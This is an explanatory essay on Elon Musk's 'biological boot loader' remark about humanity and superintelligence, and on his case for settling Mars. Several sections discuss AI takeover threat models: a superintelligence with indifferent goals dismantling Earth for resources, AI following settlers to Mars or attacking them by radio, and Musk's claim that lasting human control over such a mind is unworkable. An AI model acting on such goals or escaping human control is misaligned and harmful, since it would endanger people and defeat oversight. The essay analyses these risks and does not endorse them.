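# Elon Musk on humanity as a "biological boot loader" and the preservation of consciousness

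## The boot loader remark and how Musk's use of it changed

"Biological boot loader" is Elon Musk's phrase for the role humans may play in the history of intelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In Musk's comparison, humanity is the boot loader and the main system is a digital superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Musk first used the phrase in August 2014 to describe a possibility he hoped was untrue. In October 2026 he used the same idea to describe a success, and in December 2026 he argued that humans should remain even after machines have far surpassed them.

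Musk, born in South Africa in 1971, founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002 and runs both it and the carmaker Tesla. Quotewise, a quotation site, put his fortune at about $487 billion in October 2025. He has warned about AI while also building it, often in the same year. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX merged with xAI, which had already absorbed X (formerly Twitter), the social network where Musk posts his remarks about rockets and AI.

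The phrase is part of a wider argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. Musk counts AI among these risks, and he wants to settle Mars partly as insurance against them. The boot loader idea fits poorly with that plan. If humans exist to start something else, it is less obvious why anyone should spend heavily to maintain a second population of them on Mars.

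### What the comparison implies

When someone switches on a computer, its working memory is empty. The operating system, which will run everything else, sits on a disk where the processor cannot yet use it. The boot loader is a small program stored where the machine always checks early in startup. It copies the core of the operating system into memory and transfers control to it. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, a magazine essay on Musk's phrase, notes that the boot loader then becomes inactive but is not necessarily deleted.

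Applied to humans, the comparison implies that machine intelligence could not have started without us and can do without us once it is running. It leaves open whether humans die out, since a boot loader can sit unused on the disk for years. It also leaves open whether the handover is bad. A person could say "we are the boot loader" with dread, as a flat prediction, or with some satisfaction at a job done. Which of these Musk means depends on the words around the phrase, and he has kept changing those.

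### The 2014 tweets and Bostrom's argument

Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reproduces two tweets that Musk posted on 3 August 2014. In one, he hoped that we are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added, "Unfortunately, that is increasingly probable". In the other, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes."

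Bostrom gives the reason for alarm that the boot loader tweet leaves out, in roughly three steps. An AI that can improve its own design might quickly surpass human ability, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Its intelligence would not guarantee decent goals. In a passage that Pasick quotes, Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity or concern for others. Deliberate effort might produce a machine that values human welfare, but he thinks it is probably technically easier to build one that cares about "nothing but calculating the decimals of pi".

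The last step is that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would still be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, and humans are using some of both. Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, said that "the strong realization of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". His example was an AI that takes the Earth apart to make solar panels, with no more thought for people than builders give to an ant colony.

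Read alongside this, Musk's tweet expresses fear mostly through the word "just". A boot loader hands over to an operating system that somebody designed, but Bostrom worried that nobody would have properly chosen the superintelligence's goals. If it valued knowledge or other minds, humans might at least look like its parents, but if its goal were to calculate pi, all of human history would have served only to produce a machine that calculates digits. The 2014 pair is Musk's clearest use of the phrase to express fear. His "increasingly probable" is also a forecast, though he gave no figure or argument for it.

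### From hope to description, 2018 to 2025

Musk soon dropped the hope and said, "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively." The quote appears without a date in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk's* and probably comes from Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018. Musk was describing companies and Google Search as "cybernetic collectives" of people and machines, in which users program the AI through their questions and answers. In this view, the booting is already under way, and everyone who uses a search engine takes part. His best case was that humans "effectively merge with AI".

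Musk was still worried about AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* summarised an interview from the same period in which he called AI an "existential threat" and said it was "obvious" that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a wide margin. His remedy was to merge with machines. The boot loader remark included his prediction about digital intelligence but not his fear of it.

Musk gave the most developed version of that forecast on 29 August 2019, in a debate with Alibaba founder Jack Ma. TechNode (2019) reported that the debate was part of the opening ceremony of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to NextShark's *Elon Musk Faces Off With Jack Ma in Debate*, Musk said one could "sort of think of humanity" as a boot loader, which he described as the minimal code a computer needs to start. He gave this reason: "You couldn't evolve silicon circuits.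 There needed to be biology to get there."

This is an argument about origins. Natural selection works on things that copy themselves with small variations, and it needs each intermediate stage to survive. Cells evolved this way, but computer chips could not have, because they need purified silicon, precise machinery and a factory, none of which assembles itself by small steps in nature. So if digital minds ever exist, some evolved creature must first have become intelligent enough to build them. The argument is fairly persuasive as an account of why brains came before computers, but it supports only the "needed to start" half of the comparison. It does not show that biological life must then give way to digital minds.

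NextShark presented the remark as a grim picture of humanity coming to an end, but the quoted words do not go that far. The gloomier part of the debate was about work. Musk expected AI to make jobs "kind of pointless". He thought the last job left would probably be writing AI, until AI wrote its own software. Ma looked forward to robots that would care for old people.

On 2 April 2025 Musk referred back to his earlier remark on X and wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The changes from the 2014 tweet are small, but they all make the remark sound more accepting. He dropped "hope", "unfortunately" and "just", and replaced "increasingly probable" with "increasingly appears".

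Arena reads Musk's post as the words of a man who has given up on the human future he spent his life building, but also finds "wonder" in it at a process larger than ourselves. Musk may have felt either, but his sentence only makes a forecast. The blog post *Elon Musk* reports that he repeated the idea to a room of young engineers and founders, apparently in mid-2025, and told them how he had turned his fear of "The Terminator" into a commitment to AI. This account is second-hand, but it fits the order of events, since he had been running an AI company for about two years by then.

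### October 2026: a success condition

In early October 2026, Musk went further and called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described this as recasting his old warning and noted that he still had concerns about AI safety.

This post is the first version of the idea in which the handover looks acceptable, even good. In 2014 Musk's concern was whether humans would turn out to be more than a starting mechanism. Here the measure of success is how far superintelligence gets, so a galaxy full of machines could count as a triumph even if no people were left. Musk may not have meant anything so stark, and a short post is poor evidence of a considered view. He also had a commercial stake in both the superintelligence and the transport, since SpaceX had by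 then owned xAI for eight months.

On 20 October 2026 the biographer Walter Isaacson asked Musk how he now rated the threat from AI. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation on the business site Huxiu, Musk answers that the threat to human survival remains and that he has never denied it. He says no individual can stop the race, so he can either watch from outside or take part, and taking part at least gives him some means of steering it. The site's summary adds that he thinks permanent human control over a far greater intelligence is unworkable, and that he expects such a mind to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

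He had made the same comparison in July. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary of an interview with *The Economist*, reports that Musk doubted humans would still be in control in ten years and mentions his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of catastrophe. A forum post is a weak source, but it agrees with the Isaacson interview on the main point. So the October post is poor evidence that Musk had stopped being afraid, though he had stopped using the boot loader phrase to express that fear.

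### December 2026: humans as a safety net

Musk gave his longest known answer about the phrase in an interview released on 1 December 2026, the first episode of *Tablet* magazine's podcast series "God Coded". The Templeton Foundation describes the series as eight episodes in which technologists discuss how their views on faith and God influence what they make. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees "Good Chance" Humans Were Created* (2026) names the host as Liel Leibovitz.

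Leibovitz asked whether it would be a tragedy or simply a law of nature if humans were the boot loader for a digital superintelligence. The fullest account of Musk's reply is in another condensed translation, 虎嗅网 (Huxiu)'s *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Musk first says he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and thinks that even trillions of humans could not keep up. He says that if people captured a small part of the Sun's energy and turned it efficiently into computing, they would have about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times the intelligence of all human brains together.

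The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun's output is therefore about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times what human brains use, so Musk's figure is roughly right if machines use all of that output and think as efficiently as brains do. To reach his figure with a small part of the output, machines would have to do far more thinking per watt than brains. Even at the brain's efficiency, though, machines could far exceed human thinking with a millionth of the Sun's output, which is still more than two billion times what human brains use.

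He then argues that humans should not give way to digital intelligence, even though the comparison seems to suggest that they should. His reason is that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have at least shown that they can adapt and endure on Earth. He therefore thinks humans should remain as a last safety net for digital intelligence, even if technology one day makes human brains much cleverer. The future he likes best is that of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which vastly superior AIs act as friendly guardians and help people flourish.

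The argument depends on the difference between being powerful and being hard to destroy. A data centre can outthink any number of people, but it needs a power grid, a supply of new chips and software without a fatal fault. Humans are slow, but they can feed and reproduce themselves without a chip factory. If the machines all failed, surviving humans could in principle build them again. Computers keep their boot loaders for much the same reason, because operating systems crash and somebody has to restart the machine. Musk does not make this connection in either of the Chinese accounts, but it makes his answer a better fit for the metaphor than the idea of a program that has outlived its use.

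This is a weak defence of humanity. It gives people a place only while the robustness of digital minds is in doubt, and a few centuries of reliable operation might remove that doubt. It also values humans for what they can do for the machines. And humans can serve as a backup only if they keep the knowledge and independence to start again without help, which is hard to reconcile with living under guardians who do everything better. Musk does seem to want humans to be more than a backup. He told Leibovitz that he sides with humans, recalling his quarrel over this with Google's co-founder Larry Page. When Leibovitz asked what purpose people would have once machines had solved every problem of survival, Musk replied that they would find out when they got there, but would lose the chance if something wiped them out first.

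Accounts differ on how far Musk accepts the comparison. In the original headline of the translation that 虎嗅网 carried, he says that humans may be only the boot program for super-AI. *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为"黑猩猩部落"* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), says that he refuses to reduce humans to a piece of boot code and gives robustness as his reason. The two accounts are closer than they seem. In the translated exchange, Leibovitz brings up the phrase, and Musk neither repeats it nor rejects it. He accepts that machines will dwarf us but denies that this makes us dispensable, and "refuses" is the Phoenix reporter's word for that denial.

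The translation deserves somewhat more weight than the report because it gives the questions and answers in order, and one exchange can be checked against the English that Christianity Daily printed. In that exchange, Leibovitz asks on what grounds anyone could call human consciousness superior to a really advanced AI, and Musk answers that humans "might very well be created in the image of God". The Chinese translation has the same question and substantially the same answer, slightly shortened.

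According to these accounts, Musk made the forecast without reservation in the December interview, but treated the outcome as acceptable only if humans are still there. 凤凰网 also quotes him as saying that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is not zero.

The reports also differ on the single aim that Musk told Leibovitz his companies share, and this discrepancy is harder to settle. The version published by 虎嗅网 gives the aim as maximising the future light cone of *human* consciousness, while the 凤凰网 report omits "human". The future light cone is a term from physics for everything that actions taken now could ever affect. If Musk said "human", a universe of machine minds and no people would be a failure by his own standard, but if he didn't, it might meet that standard.

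## Musk's case for settling other planets

Musk was arguing for settling Mars well before he wrote about boot loaders. In an interview with CBS News, *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk on putting boots on the moon and Mars*, he recalls starting SpaceX because he thought that even doubling NASA's budget would bring "flags and footprints" on Mars at best, and he wanted a self-sustaining city there. He expected the company to fail, so he funded it himself at first. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk: Lipstick or a Colony on Mars?*, he had originally planned only to send a small greenhouse to Mars to get people excited and win NASA more money. By 2007, in an American television interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he was explaining why life should become multiplanetary, meaning settled permanently on more than one planet.

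Musk argues that humans should soon build a second settlement that could survive without Earth. His reasons are that consciousness may exist only on Earth, that one disaster can end a civilisation confined to one planet, and that the period in which humans are able to leave may be short.

### A candle in the dark

Musk set out the first step of his argument at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he says "we need to assume" that life and consciousness are extremely rare and that "it might only be us". He compares consciousness to a "tiny candle in a vast darkness" that could easily go out, and wants to make sure that "the light of consciousness is not extinguished". He has used the image since at least 2023, when he called humans "the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness"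 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*).

His evidence at Davos, offered half in jest, was that none of SpaceX's 9,000 satellites in orbit has ever had to steer around an alien spaceship. Those satellites stay close to Earth, so this is very weak evidence. The serious version of the argument is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across. Ships travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of its age. A civilisation that began spreading from star to star long ago would have had plenty of time to get here.

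The silence is therefore some evidence against old, expanding civilisations, but hardly any against aliens who stay at home or conscious creatures that never build a radio. This makes it weak evidence for Musk's claim, which is about consciousness. Consciousness on Earth is probably not limited to humans either, since many other animals seem to be conscious and some of them would survive a disaster that ended civilisation.

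We would also detect no aliens if civilisations arose often but soon died out. Musk takes this possibility seriously. He told Fink that travellers to other stars may find "many long-dead alien civilizations", and Rogelberg reports that in 2022 Musk commissioned a sculpture of the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that few species get past. Frequent extinctions elsewhere would be worse news for humans than being alone, because the obstacle might still lie ahead of us.

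Still, the first step doesn't have to be certain. If there is a one in ten chance that Earth has the only conscious life, a disaster that wiped out life here would have a one in ten chance of ending consciousness everywhere. Human extinction would be terrible even if the galaxy were full of conscious life. Being alone would make it worse, but the case for a second settlement depends much more on the other steps.

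### One planet as a single point of failure

A "single point of failure" is a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. SpaceX applies this engineering term to Earth in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, which it filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. The company writes, "Reliance on a single planetary home constitutes a single point of failure", and adds that this carries "existential risk with a probability of one".

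That last phrase is true only over a long enough period. The company bases it on geological and astronomical records, which show that extinction-level events happen on a timescale of millions of years. If such an event has a one in a million chance of happening each year, it is almost certain to happen within ten million years, but the chance over the next century is about one in 10,000. Natural disasters are therefore a good reason to leave Earth eventually, but any urgency has to come from dangers that people create.

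Musk says a second planet would make the "probable lifespan of consciousness" dramatically longer. A simple model with invented numbers shows that this depends on whether survivors on one planet can resettle the other. In the model, each planet has a one per cent chance per century of losing its whole population, and disasters strike the planets independently. People on one planet last 10,000 years on average. Adding a second planet raises the average to only 15,000 years if neither can ever resettle the other, but to roughly 265,000 years if survivors can repopulate the lost planet within about two centuries.

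So the dramatic gain comes from being able to resettle a lost planet, and a Mars colony that merely survived would give little of it. The model also fails if one cause, most obviously a hostile superintelligence, destroys both the original and its backup.

### A window that may close

Musk explained the third step most fully in September 2025 on *All-In*, a technology and politics podcast. In The Singju Post's transcript, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), he says the chance to make life multiplanetary exists now for the first time in Earth's four and a half billion years. He wonders whether Mars can become self-sustaining before "the civilizational arc descends".

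The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is a worry to which he attaches no probability. He spent part of the same interview on low birth rates, government debt and a West he considers suicidal, but none of these shows that humans will soon forget how to build rockets. Meanwhile, launch costs have fallen. According to SpaceX's filing, the 2010 Falcon 9 cost about $2,700 per kilogram to orbit, against a historical average of $18,500. If costs keep falling, people who wait a few decades could build the same settlement for much less.

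The better argument for starting now is that starting too late could lose the chance for good, while starting too early only wastes money. That justifies some spending, and Musk has been fairly modest about how much. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in October 2014, he suggested less than one per cent of "our resources", ranking Mars as less important than health care but more important than lipstick. If he meant the world's resources, though, one per cent of today's output is over $1 trillion a year, more than fifty times SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

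Rebecca Charbonneau, a historian at the American Institute of Physics whom Rogelberg quotes, objects to the idea of a race against catastrophe. She thinks technology leaders see a false choice between limitless prosperity and collapse, and use it to justify "technological escalation at any cost". Musk told the *All-In* hosts that Mars is a "fork in the road" for humanity, so her description fits his rhetoric, though it fits his 2014 budget less well. Her objection leaves open whether the catastrophes are likely, but it counts against using urgency as a reason to skip slower political work to prevent them.

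### When the supply ships stop

Musk would consider a Mars settlement successful if it could continue to prosper after supply ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. He told the *All-In* hosts that this self-sufficiency matters more than who gets there first or how they govern themselves, and that the first missions are "not that important".

The test is demanding because a settlement can fail it by depending on a single import. Musk said Mars would need "all of the ingredients of civilization", and that building a chip factory there would not be enough. Such a factory needs extremely pure chemicals and precise machines made in other factories. If Mars had to import even one essential part, chip production would end some time after the ships stopped coming. The computers controlling the air and water would eventually wear out, and the colony could not replace them. Even a colony with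 comfortable homes and a growing population could die out within a few decades.

Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only about every 26 months. On *All-In*, Musk said a self-sustaining Mars could take 30 years, then "roughly 25", or 10 to 15 of these launch windows. He said this would require the tonnage delivered to grow exponentially from one window to the next.

Suppose five ships land 100 tonnes each in the first window, and the number of ships doubles in each window after that. In the twelfth window, about 10,000 ships would have to land over a million tonnes, more than in all the earlier windows combined. Nearly all the cargo would arrive in the last few windows, so a few early landings would be little evidence of whether the plan was on course. Starship, the rocket meant to carry the cargo, had made 12 test flights by June 2026 but had not started delivering payloads to orbit.

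Musk's date for settling Mars has also moved. Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future* (2015) describes his dream of a Mars colony within 20 years, or by about 2035. In an X post on 8 February 2026, reproduced in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, he wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought a Moon city was possible in under ten years and a Mars city in "20+" years, with work on Mars to begin in five to seven years. If the 25 to 30 years he gave on *All-In* run from that later start, Mars would become self-sustaining between about 2056 and 2063.

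His reason for the change was speed. Rockets can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can learn from a failure and try again within weeks. SpaceX had told investors the same thing and was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Countryman (2026) relays. In his post Musk called "securing the future of civilization" the overriding priority. That is consistent with his argument, which requires a second settlement but depends little on where it is.

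### The dangers he names

The threats that Musk and SpaceX cite vary a little. On *All-In*, Musk named a third world war, a "super virus" and a meteor like the one that killed the dinosaurs. At Davos, he mentioned only "a natural disaster or a man-made disaster". In the filing, SpaceX lists asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, changes in the Sun and global conflict.

AI is missing from all three, although Musk had been calling it a mortal danger for over a decade. He discussed both AI and Mars in his MIT talk of 24 October 2014, less than three months after the boot loader tweet. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. He also said that what matters is a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars. The newspaper report that the Oxford Martin School reprinted as *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development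 is 'summoning the demon'* includes both remarks, a few paragraphs apart.

Musk's remarks about AI and Mars came from different parts of the event. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* places the AI remark more than an hour in, when someone in the audience asked whether he planned to enter the field. SpacePolicyOnline's account gives his reasons for Mars in detail and mentions AI only among the "other topics", next to space elevators. Listeners heard that Musk feared AI more than anything else and that he wanted a second home for humanity, but these accounts don't show him proposing that home as an answer to AI.

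Musk therefore added AI to his list of existential threats in October 2014, but he did not make it one of his stated reasons for settling Mars at that point. "Man-made disaster" arguably covers AI, but at Davos he brought up the *Terminator* films separately, as a reason to be careful with AI and robots. In the filing, SpaceX presents AI as a benefit, calling it "our greatest tool for innovation and navigation" in building new settlements. It also says AI makes its mission more urgent, but because of faster progress and the demand for energy. SpaceX was selling AI by then, so it would have been awkward to list AI alongside asteroids as a threat in its prospectus.

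### The argument as company purpose

The filing made Musk's argument the official purpose of a public company. SpaceX states its mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". This is a much larger ambition than protecting that light, as Musk proposed at Davos, since a backup needs only one other planet. A few pages later, the company also makes the case for protection: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

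City AM called the SpaceX IPO prospectus "notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions" in a headline, but the terms of Musk's pay are more precise. On 13 January 2026, SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 nearly equal parts, each with its own target for the company's market value, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. For any part to vest, SpaceX must also have established "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants", and Musk must still work at the company when the board certifies this.

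Under the terms in the filing, a colony of a million people and a market value of $500 billion would release the first fifteenth, but nothing is released without the colony, however high the market value. Fortune (2026) described these terms as a single condition combining all 15 targets with the colony, which makes them sound all or nothing.

The award does not include Musk's own test. As the filing words the condition, a city of a million people could meet it even if they would starve without supply ships, while a smaller, self-sufficient city would not. A million inhabitants may be a reasonable stand-in for self-sufficiency, since a full industrial economy needs many specialists, but counting people is easier than finding out whether they could survive without Earth.

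The award may also do little to motivate him. His current timetable implies that he will be about 85 to 92 when a city of that size is finished. Fortune China (2026) suggests that the Mars condition may have served at least partly to build excitement for the share sale. He can already vote the shares, but he hardly needs the votes, since Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) put his voting power at 85.1% before the sale. A second award, of about 302 million shares, depends on data centres in space, so the board has offered to pay him for putting computers as well as people beyond Earth.

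### Enlarging consciousness

Musk bases this argument on a broader "philosophy of curiosity", which he described to the *All-In* hosts. He wants to know what the universe is, how it began and how it will end, and he thinks we must increase the "scope and scale of consciousness" to find out. He credits Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with the idea that the universe is the answer and the hard part is knowing what to ask. By this reasoning, more minds, and minds that reach further, should come up with better questions.

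Musk doesn't define "scale" or "scope", but "scale" presumably means how much consciousness there is, and "scope" how much of the universe it can take in. Settling Mars would serve both by adding people and making it less likely that they all die. Under this rule, however, minds matter for what they can find out, regardless of whether their lives go well. Musk says separately that we should do everything possible to make life on Earth great.

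Musk applies the same rule to birth rates. He says collective human intelligence grew because the population grew and people stored more information, and that it will shrink if the population does. He calls having a child "an act of optimism about the future", and hopes an exciting goal such as exploring space will make people want more children.

Musk's case also includes AI, as the next stage in what he calls the "overall escalation of intelligence". He expected it to be smarter than all humans combined by about 2030. If AI counts as conscious, it could expand consciousness far faster than any baby boom or Mars colony. Musk still wants the birth rate to rise, which suggests he doesn't see machines as a full replacement for people.

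## Objections to Mars as a safeguard, and the replies

If a hostile AI could destroy humanity on Earth, it could probably reach Mars too. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reportedly made this point to Musk in the canteen of SpaceX's rocket factory in about 2012. Three published accounts of the conversation differ on who brought up AI and how Musk reacted.

Maureen Dowd told the story in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, and Taylor reprinted her opening paragraphs on a site for financial advisers. In her version, Musk calls settling other planets the most important project in the world, and Hassabis says the same of superintelligence. Musk replies that AI is one reason to go, since people will need a "bolt-hole" if it turns on them. Hassabis, amused, says the AI would follow them. Dowd adds that, according to Musk, it wouldn't follow them in some scenarios.

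Isaacson (2023) reverses the roles in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, adapted from his biography of Musk. In this account, Musk wants Mars as a precaution against world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list, but neither man mentions AI following people to Mars. Musk is silent for almost a minute, decides that Hassabis might be right, and invests $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

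The investor Peter Thiel gave a third version to the *New York Times* in June 2025. The blog New Savanna (2025) quotes the passage, in which Hassabis tells Musk that his AI "will be able to follow you to Mars" and Musk goes quiet. Thiel thinks Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point. UnHerd (2025) reports that Thiel said Musk expected "the socialist US government, the woke AI" to follow him, which is a worry more about escaping politics than about extinction.

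Isaacson's version fits the public record best, because in 2014 Musk was warning about AI and promoting Mars without presenting Mars as the answer to AI. But Musk did make the argument that Hassabis objected to. Dowd's article shows that he was treating Mars as a refuge from AI by 2017, and he still was in March 2023, when Isaacson visited him in Austin. Musk speculated then about how long people had to build a colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth, and said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

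### Patel's question

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a harder version of the objection to Musk. He said that by the time SpaceX sends people to Mars, the company's own AI model, Grok, will be on the ship. If AI is the main risk, he asked, why wouldn't it come too? According to Patel's transcript, Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about", and said that the important thing was consciousness.

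Musk then said that most future intelligence will be AI, and that this is good as long as intelligence continues, "ideally" including human intelligence. Patel asked whether the mission was for AIs on Mars to carry on even if something happened to the humans. Musk said "Yeah" and added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

This answer changes the purpose of settling Mars. In Isaacson's account of 2012, Musk wanted to preserve *human* consciousness, and an AI that killed everyone on Earth and Mars would have defeated that plan. If the aim is to preserve consciousness and intelligence of any kind, the same AI might count as a survivor. Musk avoids the objection by dropping the claim that Hassabis attacked. Mars might still protect intelligence from an asteroid, but Musk gives no reason in this reply to think it would protect people from machines.

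By Bostrom's argument, a machine that took Earth apart for materials would have the same reason to use Mars, and it might also have reason to stop survivors from building a rival. It might be able to attack the settlers by radio, without sending a rocket, because a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the planets and the settlers would depend on computers for air, water and power.

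There are exceptions. An AI might design a virus that killed everyone on Earth, then stop working when the power stations failed. An army might use AI in a war that never spread to Mars. Musk may have had cases like these in mind when he told Dowd that AI wouldn't always follow.

### What a leaky backup is worth

A backup that usually fails can still be worth having if the danger is large enough. A simple formula gives the gain in humanity's chance of survival:

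gain = p × s × (1 − c)

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, s is the chance that a self-sustaining settlement exists by then, and c is the chance that the same cause destroys the settlement too.

The figure for p for AI comes from Musk, who said at a summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great" but had a 10 to 20% chance of going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*). For natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates about 1 in 10,000 per century in *The Precipice* (2020). The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

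| Danger | p | s | c | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 50% | 0% | 0.005 |
| AI, if the settlement is probably too late | 10% | 1% | 95% | 0.005 |

In the first row, the danger is a thousand times larger than that from natural hazards, so a settlement that fails 19 times out of 20 still does 50 times as much good as a perfect backup does against natural hazards. It would keep some advantage until the chance of shared failure reached 99.9%. This is a better reply to Hassabis than the one Musk gave Patel, because Mars could be worth more against AI than against asteroids even if Hassabis is right that AI would nearly always follow people there.

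The 10% only roughly matches p. "Goes bad" might include disasters that many people survive, and Musk set no time limit, while Ord's figure covers a century. Still, Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from AI is about 1 in 10 over the century, so 10% isn't outlandish.

But a quarter of a percentage point is a small gain from building a city of a million people. Safety work that cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9.75% would do as much for humanity's survival, and it would also protect the people on Earth.

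### Musk's own dates

The table's last row covers the case in which AI arrives first. If the chance of having a settlement in time drops to 1%, Mars is worth no more against AI than against asteroids, and if the chance is zero, Mars provides no gain.

Musk's forecasts put superintelligence 24 to 35 years ahead of a self-sustaining Mars. In Riyadh he expected AI to do anything a human can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined perhaps three years after that, which means 2028 or 2029. He told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in "five or six years", which means 2031 or 2032. His current timetable for a self-sustaining Mars points to a date between 2056 and 2063.

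The dates for the first flights have also slipped. According to SpacePolicyOnline, Musk had planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. In his next plan, posted in August 2025 and reported in Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, he said the first uncrewed flight was more likely in about three and a half years. On Tim Pool's podcast in December 2026, he said he hoped for an uncrewed landing in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). By his own forecasts, the first uncrewed ship would land on Mars at about the time AI surpasses all human minds combined.

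Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that a timeline from Musk "means nothing". That may be fair, but AI would have to arrive about 25 years later than Musk expects, or the Martian city about 25 years sooner, for the city to come first.

SpaceX's spending doesn't help to close this gap, because the company that wants to build the backup is spending more on AI, which brings superintelligence closer, than on space. Its prospectus, which counts xAI for the whole of 2025, shows capital spending that year of $12.7 billion on AI and $3.8 billion on the space business. The space business also spent $3 billion on Starship research. In the first quarter of 2026, capital spending on AI was more than seven times that on space.

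Going to the Moon first might produce a settlement sooner, but the Moon is a worse refuge from AI than Mars because a radio signal from Earth reaches it in just over a second. SpaceX also expects its lunar presence to enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", and Musk told Patel that he would love to watch a launcher on the Moon shoot AI satellites into deep space, one after another. People living near these operations would already have advanced AI close by before anything went wrong.

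Musk could reply that AI will speed up the work. Robots might build a Martian city much faster than people could, which would raise s. But a hostile AI could also more easily take over a city that robots built and maintain, which raises c.

He could also argue that the danger from AI will last longer than its first few decades. If nine-tenths of the risk falls before Mars is ready and the other figures stay the same, the remaining tenth still gives a gain of 0.025 percentage points, five times the figure for natural hazards. By then, however, AI would have had decades to improve. If the chance of shared failure rose from 95% to 99%, the gain would fall to the same level as for natural hazards.

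### Whether people can live there

All this assumes that SpaceX can build the settlement. Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, reported that SpaceX, in an earlier version of its filing, described its lunar and interplanetary plans as relying on "unproven technologies". According to the June prospectus, Starship must refuel in orbit before it can go to the Moon or Mars, which means moving extremely cold propellant between ships in near-weightlessness. The company offers "no assurance" in the prospectus that Starship will meet its objectives on time, "if at all".

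US law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so shields them from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts of failure. Starship's record is more informative. It had reached orbit by October 2026, a decade after Musk unveiled the plan, but still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before full missions to the Moon and Mars (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). The experts Aerospace America consulted were perhaps most concerned about the many steps, on the way and on the surface, that no organisation has demonstrated.

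Getting people to Mars may be easier than sustaining a population there. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue that nobody knows whether humans can safely have children on Mars. Its gravity is 38% of Earth's, and the only people who have lived in partial gravity are the Apollo astronauts, who spent about three days on the Moon at most. Settlers would also have to cope with radiation and with soil containing perchlorates, salts that can harm the thyroid. If they couldn't raise healthy children, the settlement would die out even if it could make its own computer chips.

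The Weinersmiths also see legal trouble. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space and makes each of them responsible for what its companies do there. A SpaceX city on Mars would therefore remain under US government supervision. Other powers might object to a permanent American city on the best site, even if its lawyers said it was not a territorial claim.

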